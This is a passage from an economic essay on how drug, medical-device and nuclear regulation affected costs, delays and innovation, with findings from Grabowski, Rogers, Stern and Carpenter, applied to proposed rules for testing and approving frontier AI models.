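Grabowski gives two reasons why this doesn't rule out the law as a cause. First, European governments also tightened their drug rules after thalidomide. Second, American firms had between 38 and 47 percent of British prescription drug sales from 1962 to 1974. If an American law led those firms to discover fewer drugs, they would also have had fewer to sell in Britain.

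The economist Stanley Lebergott thought thalidomide itself was responsible, because doctors had learned that a new drug could be a disaster and companies had learned that one bad product could ruin them. He argued that companies would have tested fewer adventurous drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Dr. Pettinga, a scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly, said that toxicology had become more sophisticated and expensive, and that companies would have adopted the new tests anyway to avoid lawsuits and protect their reputations.

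These last two explanations are hard to separate from the law's effect in any study of a single country, because all three would produce a decline at the same time.

In 1972, Martin Baily made the first attempt to separate the effect of regulation from that of exhausted research opportunities. He looked at the number of new drugs per dollar of research, rather than the number of new drugs alone. His equation included whether the year was after 1961 and how many drugs companies had launched over the previous several years, on the theory that each discovery leaves fewer to be made. In data from 1954 to 1969, both mattered. His estimate for regulation implied that the 1962 amendments had multiplied the research cost of a new drug by 3.8.

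Baily's result didn't hold up when Grabowski and colleagues ran the same equation with data up to 1974. The term for past discoveries became statistically insignificant, and the term for regulation grew so much that it implied a nearly tenfold increase in cost. Five extra years of data shouldn't triple the estimated effect of a law passed in 1962. Baily's estimate of the law's effect evidently included a decline that continued year after year for other reasons.

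### Britain as the comparison

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to estimate how research productivity would have changed without the amendments. Britain had a strong drug industry and similar standards of medicine, and its scientists read the same journals, but it didn't require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. If research opportunities were running out, or thalidomide had frightened companies, productivity should have fallen in both countries, so any extra fall in the United States could be the effect of American regulation.

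For each country, they counted the new chemical entities that were both discovered and introduced there. They left out imported discoveries because so many British launches were American drugs. Then they divided the count by the country's research spending about five years earlier, to allow for the time it takes to develop a drug.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
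| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

(The figures are new chemical entities per million dollars of research, in 1963 dollars.)

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Dividing the US decline by the British one leaves an unexplained extra fall of about twofold in the United States. This is a difference-in-differences estimate that uses ratios instead of subtraction.

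The full analysis is a bit more careful. Grabowski and colleagues first estimated that British productivity fell by about 15 percent a year from 1960 to 1970. They assumed that American productivity would have fallen at that rate too, and then estimated how much further it dropped once the amendments arrived:

log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85 D − 0.10 T₁ − 0.15 T₂

N is the number of new drugs and E is the earlier research spending. D is 0 up to 1961 and 1 afterwards. T₁ counts the years up to 1960 and T₂ the years since. The 0.15 is the British figure, which was imposed on the equation instead of being estimated from American data. The coefficient on D means the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by e^0.85, or about 2.3.

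They also measured regulation by how long the FDA took to approve a drug, which gave a factor of about 1.9. Both estimates fell slightly when they allowed for the growing delay between research and launch. They concluded that regulation had raised the cost per drug by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 and accounted for more than a third of the total increase.

A higher cost per drug doesn't by itself show how many drugs the law prevented, because companies may also change their research budgets. If each drug costs twice as much, the same budget produces half as many, but research spending was rising at the time. Grabowski and colleagues thought companies might not have finished adjusting, because the economist David Schwartzman had estimated that the return on drug research fell from 22.8 percent in the early 1960s to 6.6 percent for drugs introduced from 1966 to 1972.

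### Is Britain a fair comparison?

Britain also tightened its rules in 1963, when it set up a committee to review the safety of drugs before sale, something the United States had required since 1938. Some of the British decline may therefore be an effect of British regulation, in which case the study subtracts too much and underestimates the American effect. Grabowski and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in British productivity in 1963 and found none that was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the British rules had no effect, because they had only eleven years of data and their best estimate was still a drop of about 30 percent.

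Spillovers also cause underestimation. To sell in America, British companies had to run the tests that American law required, which made British research more expensive too. Counting only drugs discovered in Britain doesn't correct for this.

Grabowski and colleagues acknowledged both problems and chose their assumptions so that errors would mostly understate the law's harm. They called a doubling of cost a minimum estimate.

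"Minimum" is too confident, because some errors could go the other way. The British data begin in 1960, only two years before the amendments, which is too short a period to check whether American and British productivity had been moving in parallel. American productivity was already falling by about 10 percent a year in the 1950s, but there is no British figure to compare. The count also leaves out any drug that an American laboratory discovered and its owner sold only abroad, even though the research succeeded and only American patients lost out.

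A more basic limit is that the study compares one country that passed the law with one that didn't. Anything else that hurt American but not British drug research in the early 1960s would look like an effect of regulation, and the formal margins of error don't account for that possibility.

Britain's later experience supports the regulatory explanation. In 1971 a new law required proof that drugs worked and notification of human trials. British productivity in 1970–74 was less than half its 1966–70 level, while American productivity fell by only about a quarter. The British decline came a little sooner than the law would explain, given how long drugs take to develop. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if these requirements were expensive, and it would be an odd coincidence if research opportunities had run out in America in 1962 and in Britain in 1971.

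The amendments probably made new drugs much more expensive to develop, and a reasonable central estimate is that they doubled the cost. Peltzman's claim that they explain the whole decline is very hard to reconcile with a threefold fall in Britain.

### Fewer firms with new drugs

In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, the same group (Grabowski and Vernon, 1977) found that the number of firms introducing at least one new chemical entity fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71. They concluded that higher costs and risks had concentrated innovation in large multinational companies.

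That is partly because there were 76 new drugs instead of 233. With fewer drugs, fewer firms will have one, even if large and small firms suffer equally. In fact, the average number of drugs per innovating firm fell from 4.6 to 3.3.

Their better evidence concerns the four largest drug companies, whose share of all drug sales stayed at about 26 percent. Their share of sales from newly introduced drugs, however, rose from 24 to 48.7 percent, with nearly all of the increase coming after 1966. A delay makes sense, since drugs already in development in 1962 would have taken years to reach the market, but a few best-sellers could also have produced much of the change.

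### The long decline in drug productivity

Later research suggests the 1962 law was one episode in a much longer decline in the productivity of drug research. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, report that the number of new drugs per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010. They call this Eroom's Law ("Moore" spelled backwards), in contrast to Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* (2026) puts the total decline at about 80-fold.

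If the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug, they cut productivity as much as nine years of this trend normally would. That is a large effect for one law, but it leaves a 40-fold decline unexplained, and a single change in 1962 can't explain why productivity kept halving in the 1980s and 1990s.

Productivity also seems to have fallen faster than the long-run trend in both countries during the 1960s. At the long-run rate, it would have fallen by a factor of about 1.8 between 1960–61 and 1966–70, but in Britain it fell by a factor of three. This comparison is rough because the long-run figures come from a different count. Something beyond the usual decline was therefore affecting British research too, and the obvious candidates are thalidomide, the British safety reviews and the cost of satisfying the FDA. This suggests that Grabowski and colleagues subtracted too much.

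Regulation may also have contributed to the long decline, if regulators kept asking for more evidence. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* (2021) lists rising demands for evidence and more cautious regulators among the causes, along with companies' tendency to add staff and complexity, and a change in how they search for drugs.

Scannell and Bosley doubt the most popular alternative explanation, that researchers have already picked the low-hanging fruit. People who say this rarely explain what the fruit is, and they tend to forget how hard the old discoveries were. Often their only evidence that the remaining discoveries are harder is that research has become less productive, which the theory was supposed to explain. Scannell and Bosley also separate this theory from what they call the "better than the Beatles" problem, in which old drugs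 stay on sale, so a new one has to improve on them to be worth much, even if it was no harder to discover. The term for past discoveries in Baily's equation mixed up the two.

Scientific advances can reverse the trend, at least in one field. *Cancer medicines* (2024) describes how, starting in the 1990s, drugs aimed at particular molecular targets turned cancer from a neglected area into the one that rescued the industry.

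### Medical devices that moved to a lighter class

Studies of drug regulation from the 1970s rely on evidence from one law and a handful of countries. Medical devices allow many more comparisons, because the FDA regulates thousands of device types and sometimes moves one to a different level of scrutiny.

There are three levels. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need premarket approval based on clinical evidence. Class II devices usually need only a review showing that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. For most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, the manufacturer just registers its facility. Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, cites an industry survey that puts the average cost of bringing a Class III device to market at about $94 million, of which $75 million is for satisfying the FDA. For Class II the FDA-related cost is $24 million.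 (Most of the 204 firms in the survey were at an early stage, so these may not be typical figures for a large manufacturer.)

Rogers studied what happened to innovation when the FDA moved device types down a class. His main worry was that the FDA might do this just when innovation was about to increase anyway. He therefore excluded cases where a manufacturer had asked for the change, because patents had increased much more in those cases. That left only 12 device types that moved from Class III to Class II. The timing of these decisions looks fairly arbitrary. For example, the FDA took ten years to announce that it would reclassify soft contact lenses for daily wear, largely because the evidence it needed was in manufacturers' confidential files.

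He compared the reclassified devices with three groups. His preferred group had similar numbers of patents and FDA submissions before reclassification, and the two followed similar trends in the decade before the change. The second group contained devices that address similar medical problems but stayed in Class III, such as extended-wear contact lenses. The third contained devices that the FDA reclassified later.

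After devices moved from Class III to Class II, patents rose by about 140 percent and submissions of new devices to the FDA by about 315 percent in the preferred comparison. The other comparisons gave similar or larger increases. Later patents cited the new patents more often, and stock markets valued them more highly, so the increase did not consist only of trivial inventions.

The submissions figure is the better guide to the effect on what patients could get, and the patent figure to the effect on research. Submissions jumped as soon as the rules changed, because companies had products waiting, including some they were already selling in Europe. Patents rose gradually over the following years, as one would expect if companies were starting new research. Rogers found no sign that this extra research displaced work on similar devices.

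Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a much smaller effect. Patents rose by about 62 percent in the preferred comparison, an increase that isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. The size of the effect is quite uncertain, because the other two comparison groups gave a statistically significant increase of about 200 percent. Most of the gain seems to come from removing the most demanding kind of review.

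New firms benefited most. After a type of device moved to Class II, the number of firms making their first ever FDA submission rose by 600 percent. The base was low, so for a given type of device this meant going from about one new firm every fourteen years to one every two years. Submissions from the firms with the least experience of FDA review rose by about 850 percent, compared with 50 percent for the most experienced.

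Prices fell only after devices moved to Class I. Rogers reports that medical procedures using these devices became 32 percent cheaper, but that is a logarithmic figure, equivalent to an ordinary fall of about 27 percent. The size of the fall depends on which procedures are linked to which devices. Rogers used an AI model to link them, and when he used human coders' links instead, the fall was only about 13 percent.

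### What happened to safety

Reported hospitalisations rose after devices moved from Class III to Class II, although Rogers summarises his results by saying that severe adverse events didn't increase. In his preferred comparison, the rise was about three hospitalisations a year for each type of device, from a starting point of one every four years, and was statistically significant. The other two comparisons give nearly the same estimate with wider margins of error. Deaths also rose in all three, though none of those estimates is statistically significant.

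Hospitalisations may have risen because more people were using the devices, which is probably the case if four times as many products were competing for patients. To tell whether this kind of deregulation made each device riskier, Rogers would need the number of hospitalisations per patient. He could link only 3 of the 12 device types to data on use, which was too few to settle the question.

The evidence for moves to Class I is better, and the result is more surprising. Hospitalisations were 61 to 71 percent lower than Rogers estimated they would have been without the change. For these moves, he had data on the use of 15 device types, and the improvement remained when he adjusted for use.

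He attributes the improvement in safety to liability. At the time, a company could cite the FDA's review of its Class II device as a defence in court. When the FDA stopped reviewing the device, the company lost that defence and had more reason to avoid injuring people. Two other results fit this explanation. Safety improved more at large firms, which have enough money to pay damages, than at small ones, which can escape them through bankruptcy. And when the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, after companies had already lost the legal defence, safety didn't change. The finding is about replacing a fairly weak review with a real threat of lawsuits, so it wouldn't apply to a deregulation that left companies no more exposed to lawsuits than before.

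Rogers also estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II tends to make it safer if it has been around for more than about 30 years, and less safe if it is newer. For moves to Class I, the cutoff is about 63 years. Both cutoffs are rough because he fitted them to a scattered set of device types. The pattern makes sense, because after enough years of use, manufacturers and regulators know how a product fails.

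Rogers acknowledges that his results concern only established devices that the FDA had judged to be among the less risky in their class. The results don't show what would happen if the FDA stopped reviewing completely new kinds of implant.

### From clinical trials to tests of AI models

Proving that a drug works is a large part of the cost of developing it. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* (2024) attributes 50 to 58 percent of research costs to the development stage, which follows discovery and preclinical work. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* (2023) reports one study that found a median cost of $985 million per new drug and another that found an average of around $2.8 billion. Only about a tenth of the drugs that enter human trials are approved, so the cost of each approved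 drug includes the cost of many that failed.

Not all of this is compliance cost. Pettinga argued that companies would run some of the trials anyway, to learn whether the drug works and to avoid harming their customers. But if Grabowski and colleagues are roughly right, the additional requirements of 1962 about doubled the total cost.

No current AI law is anything like that. A law would have to make a company of Anthropic's size spend roughly an extra $10 billion a year to double the cost of a new model, as the amendments did for a new drug. The drug and device studies are therefore poor evidence against the disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

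They are more relevant to proposals for mandatory testing, whose cost would depend on what developers had to prove. Amodei's proposal covers safety and doesn't require developers to show that a model is useful. In that respect it resembles the 1938 drug law more than the 1962 amendments. As Grabowski and Vernon point out, innovation flourished under the 1938 law, and by the end of the 1950s companies were introducing more than 50 new chemical entities a year. However, the 1938 law also had light testing requirements and a sixty-day limit. An AI law with heavier testing requirements and no time limit could be much more expensive, even if it covered only safety.

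Drug trials cost so much because they need many patients and take years. A regulator can test whether a model can break into a computer network by having it attack a simulated one, without any human subjects. If most tests were of this kind, their direct cost would be small for a frontier developer. But some dangers depend on what people do with a model. If a regulator required controlled trials with human users, or a long trial release before the full one, testing AI would be much more like testing drugs, and the developer might have to repeat the trials for each major version.

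Rogers's work suggests that regulators should relax their requirements as they learn how a product fails. That would be difficult to do for individual AI models, because developers replace them so quickly. A regulator could instead do it for whole categories, for example by dropping the full review for models no more capable than ones the public has already used for some time. Frontier developers would gain little, because their newest models would still need the full review.

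## Waiting for approval and not knowing the outcome

Testing a frontier model may cost little compared with a drug trial, but the developer still has to wait for the regulator's answer, which delays sales. The length of the wait may also be hard to predict. If the developer doesn't know what evidence will satisfy the regulator, it may run the wrong tests and have to start again.

An unpredictable wait can be worse for a start-up than a predictable one of the same average length. Suppose one regulator always takes three months to decide, while another is equally likely to decide immediately or take six months. A large company with many products loses about the same amount under either. A start-up with enough cash for four months will survive the wait under the first regulator, but has an even chance of running out of money under the second.

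Review times can be very unpredictable. The FDA took an average of nearly 599 days to approve the riskiest medical devices in the first half of 2026, compared with about 402 a year earlier, according to MedTech Dive (2026). It approved only 23 such devices in those six months, and a few very slow cases raised the average.

### The first device of its kind

The FDA gives each type of device a product code. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, compared the first high-risk device in each new code with later ones. The sample covered 847 approvals in 249 codes, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015). The first devices spent 34 percent (7.2 months) longer in review, which implies about 28 months for them and 21 for later devices. Stern roughly calculates that the cost of such a delay is at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing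 a new high-risk device to market.

Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device was, so the time needed to understand new technology doesn't seem to explain the delays. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* describes a good example, implantable defibrillators. The FDA approved the first one in 1983. From 1998 it put some modified versions under a new product code, and these took longer to approve even though its reviewers had known the technology for fifteen years.

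Stern's explanation is that companies weren't sure what data to collect, and the FDA's reviewers weren't sure how to judge the results of different kinds of study. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that after the FDA published guidelines for nine types of device, later reviews became about 40 percent shorter, a saving of 6.1 months. The saving was 2.8 months for heart valves and 6.6 months for drug-releasing stents. Some of this may come from practice, since the FDA presumably writes guidelines after it has seen a few applications, but the evidence on defibrillators suggests that practice alone doesn't shorten reviews much.

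Stern (2013) pointed out that the comparison covers only devices that won approval and stayed on the market, so it can't show whether pioneers also face a higher risk of refusal.

Small firms were less likely to pioneer devices. In Stern's comparison, the share of financially constrained firms was 25 to 52 percent lower among pioneers than among followers. This fits the theory that small firms can't afford the extra wait, as well as Rogers's finding that new firms benefited most when the FDA moved devices to a lighter class. But small firms might pioneer fewer devices for other reasons, such as having fewer engineers, which Stern's comparison doesn't rule out.

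An AI law could easily create the same problem. Suppose it required developers to show that a model's risks were "acceptable" without specifying any tests. The first developer to reach a dangerous new capability would spend months working out with the regulator what counts as evidence, and its rivals could then copy the application. Publishing the tests would shorten the wait, but developers could train their models to pass them. The regulator might do better to publish the method and the passing standard but keep the individual test questions secret.

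### Paying for faster drug reviews

In 1992 Congress tried to speed up drug reviews with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire reviewers, and in return the FDA agreed to finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline. The deadline was six months for drugs that offered a significant advance and twelve months for other drugs. A 1997 law cut the twelve months to ten. The 1992 law did not change the evidence required for approval, so it is a fairly good test of what happens when only the review gets shorter.

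In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues report that approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. They attribute about two-thirds of the fall, between six and seven months, to the law, and most of that came in the first five years.

That large gain in speed mainly got the same drugs to patients sooner. It probably had only a small effect on the number of new drugs. If the CBO's estimate that a nine-month delay means 2 percent fewer new drugs also holds in reverse, saving six or seven months would add about 1.5 percent, or one drug every year or two.

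Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the law was worth between $14 billion and $31 billion to drug companies and patients together. The companies' share, $7 billion to $11 billion, is the part that would encourage more research. Philipson and colleagues also estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later left the market for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000.

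The weak point is the 56,000 figure, which they described as an extreme upper bound. It depends on how much harm those drugs did, and critics argue that the underlying data greatly understate the harm from one of them, the painkiller Vioxx. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Millions of people had taken it, so a modest change in the assumed risk changes the total substantially.

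### Approvals just before the deadline

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examines whether the deadlines made the FDA's decisions worse. It first shows that they affected the timing of those decisions. For drugs with a six-month deadline, the chance of approval in a given month was eight times higher in month six than in month four, and by month eight it had fallen nearly twelvefold. For other drugs the peak came in month twelve, and when Congress moved the deadline to ten months, the peak moved too. Neither peak existed before the 1992 law. This pattern is hard to explain without the deadlines.

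The study then followed 337 drugs after approval. Compared with other drugs, those the FDA approved in the last two months before their deadlines had about 6.9 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

Both figures are very imprecise, because few drugs have problems this serious. Given the standard error for withdrawals, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 32. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that in an earlier study by Carpenter's group, 14 percent of the 97 drugs approved close to the deadline (about fourteen) had severe safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the other 216 (about six or seven). The FDA replied with its own figures, which also showed more withdrawals among the deadline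 drugs, but the difference was not statistically significant. CTV News reported that the researchers rechecked their data and stood by the result.

Another explanation for the pattern is that reviewers tend to use all the time they have on drugs that raise difficult questions, so these drugs would cluster near the deadline even if nobody rushed. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs that were similar in novelty and other recorded features and still found more problems among those approved near the deadline, but they couldn't adjust for doubts that only the reviewers knew about. They also had some evidence of rushing. The FDA consulted its outside advisory committees less often under the deadlines, and its staff complained in a 2003 government survey about hurrying to finish the labels.

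So the deadlines probably did some harm, though how much is unclear. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the law may still have done more good than harm.

A later FDA programme saved time without the same side effect. The agency gives "breakthrough" status to drugs that treat serious diseases and look very promising in early trials, then advises the companies closely on what evidence it needs. Chandra, Kao and colleagues found that this shortened clinical development by 23 percent without making the drugs less safe after approval. Inexperienced firms gained most, as one would expect if they had been least sure what the FDA wanted. These were unusually promising drugs, so the approach might work less well for ordinary ones. Still, this finding and Stern's results on guidelines suggest that a regulator should first try to shorten reviews by telling companies what to prove, and be more careful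 about promising an answer by a fixed date.

### Long trials and the choice of research

Companies usually spend much longer on a drug's trials than the FDA spends reviewing the results. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) studies whether the length of trials affects which cancer drugs companies develop. Before approving a cancer drug, the FDA usually wants evidence that it helps patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly if most patients would otherwise die within a year or two, but not if most would live for ten years.

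Two prostate cancer trials reported results in 2011. A private company paid for a three-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread through the body. The US National Cancer Institute paid for an eighteen-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread.

The same thing happens across cancer research. Budish and colleagues matched clinical trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival rates for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Combinations with a five-year survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.7 percent fewer trials. Nearly 12,000 trials enrolled patients whose cancer had spread, just over 6,000 enrolled patients whose cancer hadn't, and fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

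Companies could have good reasons for this. Treatments for early cancers might be harder to improve on, or patients with deadly cancers might be willing to pay more for a new drug. To test these explanations, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas. For these cancers the FDA accepts a "surrogate endpoint", an early measurement that predicts survival, such as a change in blood cell counts. A trial for a mild leukaemia therefore needn't take longer than one for a deadly leukaemia.

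Among these blood cancers, those with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. As a group, they had 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. The best evidence that waiting time explains the difference comes from the deadliest cancers, where survival trials are quick anyway. Blood cancers that deadly had about as many trials as other cancers. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials among the deadliest cancers too.

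They estimate from this comparison that each year of waiting changes research investment by 7 to 23 percent, and that American cancer patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. The second estimate is much more speculative because it assumes that research on other cancers would have succeeded about as often as research on blood cancers did.

There are two likely reasons why companies avoid long trials. Managers may be too impatient, or the patent may be running out. A patent usually lasts twenty years from the date of filing, so every year in trials is a year less of protected sales. Budish and colleagues can't tell which matters more. If it is mainly patents, governments could start the clock at approval instead. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a 2026 economic model in which giving back three years of patent life for the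 riskiest devices raises development effort by 13.5 percent. That is less per year than most of the range for cancer drugs, partly because the extra years come at the end of a product's life and companies discount them heavily. (It is also a prediction from a model and not something anyone has observed.)

The danger of surrogate endpoints is that a drug may improve the measurement without helping the patient. This doesn't seem to have been a big problem for blood cancers. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both mild and deadly blood cancers, while the gains for other cancers were mostly among the deadly ones.

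Most tests of AI models are surrogate endpoints too. A simulated network attack gives results in days, but it is only a stand-in for what criminals would do with the model. Doctors had decades of patient records to check that blood counts predict survival, while nobody has a comparable record linking simulated attacks to real ones. A regulator that relied on such tests would therefore get an answer sooner but have less confidence in it.

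### A nine-month model and a three-month review

Patents matter less to AI developers, whose models usually stop selling when a rival releases a better one. The cost of a review therefore depends on whether the rival has to wait too, and the difference can be large. Suppose a new model earns $100 million a month in profit for nine months, or $900 million in all, before a rival's model replaces it.

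If a three-month review delays only this model, the developer loses $300 million, a third of the total. The rival's release date, like a patent's expiry date, doesn't change when the review runs long.

If every developer waits three months, the model still earns $900 million, but the delay costs its developer about $18 million at the CBO's 8.6 percent discount rate. The rule therefore costs a developer more than fifteen times as much if it doesn't apply to rivals.

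This only works if the delays are equal. Suppose reviews take three months on average, but some take one month and others take five. A developer that waits five months, and whose rival then waits one, sells its model for five months before the rival's comes out. If the waits are reversed, it sells for thirteen. The average is still nine, but each developer could gain or lose hundreds of millions of dollars depending on how busy the regulator is. If pioneers waited longer, as Stern found for devices, the delays would also put whoever was first to reach a new capability at a disadvantage.

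Waiting for approval delays releases but doesn't necessarily slow research. Suppose a developer releases a new model every nine months and keeps working during reviews. A three-month review would make every model three months late, but models would still come out nine months apart, so the delay wouldn't grow. The pace would slow only if each review held up work on the next model, for example because the developer needed revenue from the current one or wanted to see how customers used it.

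It also matters whether the developer can use the model itself during the wait. Suppose that having the new model speeds up the company's own research by a factor of s. If the law restricts only its release, the company keeps this advantage throughout. If the law also bars internal use for three months, the next model is late by

3 × (1 − 1/s) months

If a model makes research 20 percent faster, s is 1.2 and the delay is half a month. If it doubles the speed of research, the delay is a month and a half. Unlike the one-off delay in releases, this delay recurs with every generation, and it grows as models become more useful for research. A rule on internal use could therefore slow frontier AI more than a rule on release, while costing the developer less in immediate sales.

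The internal speed-up doesn't compensate a developer for lost sales, since the developer would have had it anyway. But it means that a release restriction can widen the gap between what a company has and what the public knows about. How much this matters depends on the size of the speed-up, and the factors of 1.2 and 2 here are only examples.

### What a regulator can learn during a delay

Some approval delays are worthwhile. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in the United States with those in the European Union, which required less testing. They found signs that the extra US testing gave doctors and patients useful information. In their model, the US level of testing was about right after accounting for delay, and the EU would have benefited from more. They also found that monitoring devices after they go on sale could bring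 further benefits.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, examines the value of waiting to adopt technologies such as AI. In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous, and society learns about the danger over time. Businesses that adopt the technology may be unable to go back to the old one if it proves harmful. The best policy is therefore to adopt it slowly at first, and faster as disaster comes to seem less likely. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption, because there is more to lose.

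This conclusion depends heavily on how people learn about the danger. Joshua Gans argued in a 2025 article that if people mostly discover AI harms by using the technology, holding it back also delays the discovery. In that case faster adoption may be better, especially if it is easy to reverse. Both arguments are sound given their assumptions, and which one applies depends on the danger. Learning by use is clearly a bad way to deal with irreversible disasters. A regulator can find out before release whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but it probably can't find out how millions of people will come to depend on a model for advice until they have started using it.

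The value of a delay depends on whether it changes what happens. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of containing a flaw that would do $50 billion of damage, and a three-month review would catch the flaw four times out of five. The review prevents $800 million of expected damage. If a one-month review would catch it just as often, the other two months prevent no further damage. Much of the extra wait that Stern measured seems to have been similarly useless, since it came from confusion about the application and not from investigating the device.

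A regulator also has to rely on what developers tell it, and developers who want to move faster than the regulator does may not be candid. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) finds that when the regulator doesn't know how or how fast the developer will learn, the policy that does best in the worst case is a fixed tax on risky research together with a hard limit on the amount of experimentation. The paper compares this to a "regulatory sandbox", in which companies try out a new product under restrictions.

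For a finished model, this kind of limit could mean releasing it only to a restricted group of customers during the review. In the nine-month example, if those customers brought in a fifth of the usual profit, a developer whose rivals weren't delayed would lose $240 million instead of $300 million. The regulator would also see some real use before deciding, which it can't do if nobody outside the company is allowed to use the model.

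## Safety rules that change during construction: nuclear power

In the 1970s, American electricity companies often began building a nuclear plant without knowing what safety rules it would have to meet by the time they finished. Drug companies, by comparison, know roughly what the FDA will want before they start their most expensive trials. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, kept issuing new requirements and often applied them to plants already under construction. Construction costs rose several-fold in the same period, and people still disagree about how much of the rise the rules caused.

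Regulators had good reasons for some of the changes. According to IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), designers hadn't considered earthquakes until a company proposed a plant at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault. Later analysis showed that severe earthquakes could happen in many more places than anyone had thought. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that the number of official guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. A 1971 court decision about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland also forced the regulator to revise its rules, which affected 88 reactors that were seeking permits or under construction.

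### What a late change costs

If engineers know that a pipe has to run through a beam, they can include the hole in the beam's design. If the beam is already in place, workers may have to cut the hole on site and strengthen the beam, or engineers may have to move the pipe, which then gets in the way of something else. IFP points out that everyone else may have to stop work in the meantime, and a nuclear site can have up to 5,000 construction workers.

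The company also owes more interest the longer it waits. Suppose it borrows $500 million at the start of each year for six years to build a $3 billion plant, at 8 percent interest. When the plant opens, the company owes $3.96 billion.

Now suppose that after four years a new rule requires stronger pipe supports. The company stops all other work for two years, spends $200 million a year tearing out and replacing pipes, and then finishes the plant. It owes $4.96 billion at opening, about $1 billion more than it would have without the rule. The rework accounts for $400 million of the increase, and interest accounts for the other $600 million or so.

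Most of the extra interest comes from the money the company had already borrowed. If it owes D when work stops, the interest rate is r and the pause lasts m years, the pause adds

D × ((1 + r)^m − 1)

In the example D is $2.43 billion, so the pause alone adds $405 million, and the company then pays interest on that amount too. D is larger when the change comes later.

If the original drawings had included the stronger supports, at an added cost of $100 million, the company would have owed only about $130 million more at opening. The same rule therefore costs more than seven times as much when it is introduced after four years.

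Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared cost models of two similar American plants entering service in 1987. The plant representing good construction experience took 72 months and cost $1.46 billion before interest, while the one representing typical experience took 98 months and cost $2.53 billion. In their model, rework caused 48 percent of the difference in total cost, slow work on site 30 percent, interest 18 percent and late deliveries 4 percent. They used a 4 percent interest rate, which they acknowledge is very low for the 1980s, so the real share of interest was larger.

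### American costs before and after Three Mile Island

Economists usually compare plants by their "overnight" cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight and accrued no interest. American costs rose with or without interest. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) found that, including financing, plants begun in 1966–67 cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity and those begun in 1974–75 about $3,100, in 1982 dollars.

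Companies also badly underestimated these costs and how long construction would take. For plants begun in 1974–75, they expected an overnight cost of $615 per kilowatt and a construction time of 68 months. The actual averages were about $2,350 and 132 months.

Costs fell during the 1950s and early 1960s, but Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) argue in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that the early demonstration reactors were too small and too different from later ones to be a good guide to their costs. *Cost escalation in nuclear power*, a Caltech report, attributes the increases before 1970 to the regulatory process and to shortages in the industries that built and supplied the plants. For increases after 1970, it puts more weight on licensing changes that outside objectors brought about, such as environmental reviews.

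Reactor costs were already rising fast when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. The Cato Institute reports that among the 48 reactors begun between 1967 and 1978 and finished before the accident, costs rose by 190 percent over the period.

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that plants finished after the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke treats the cost difference as the result of changes that regulators imposed during construction.

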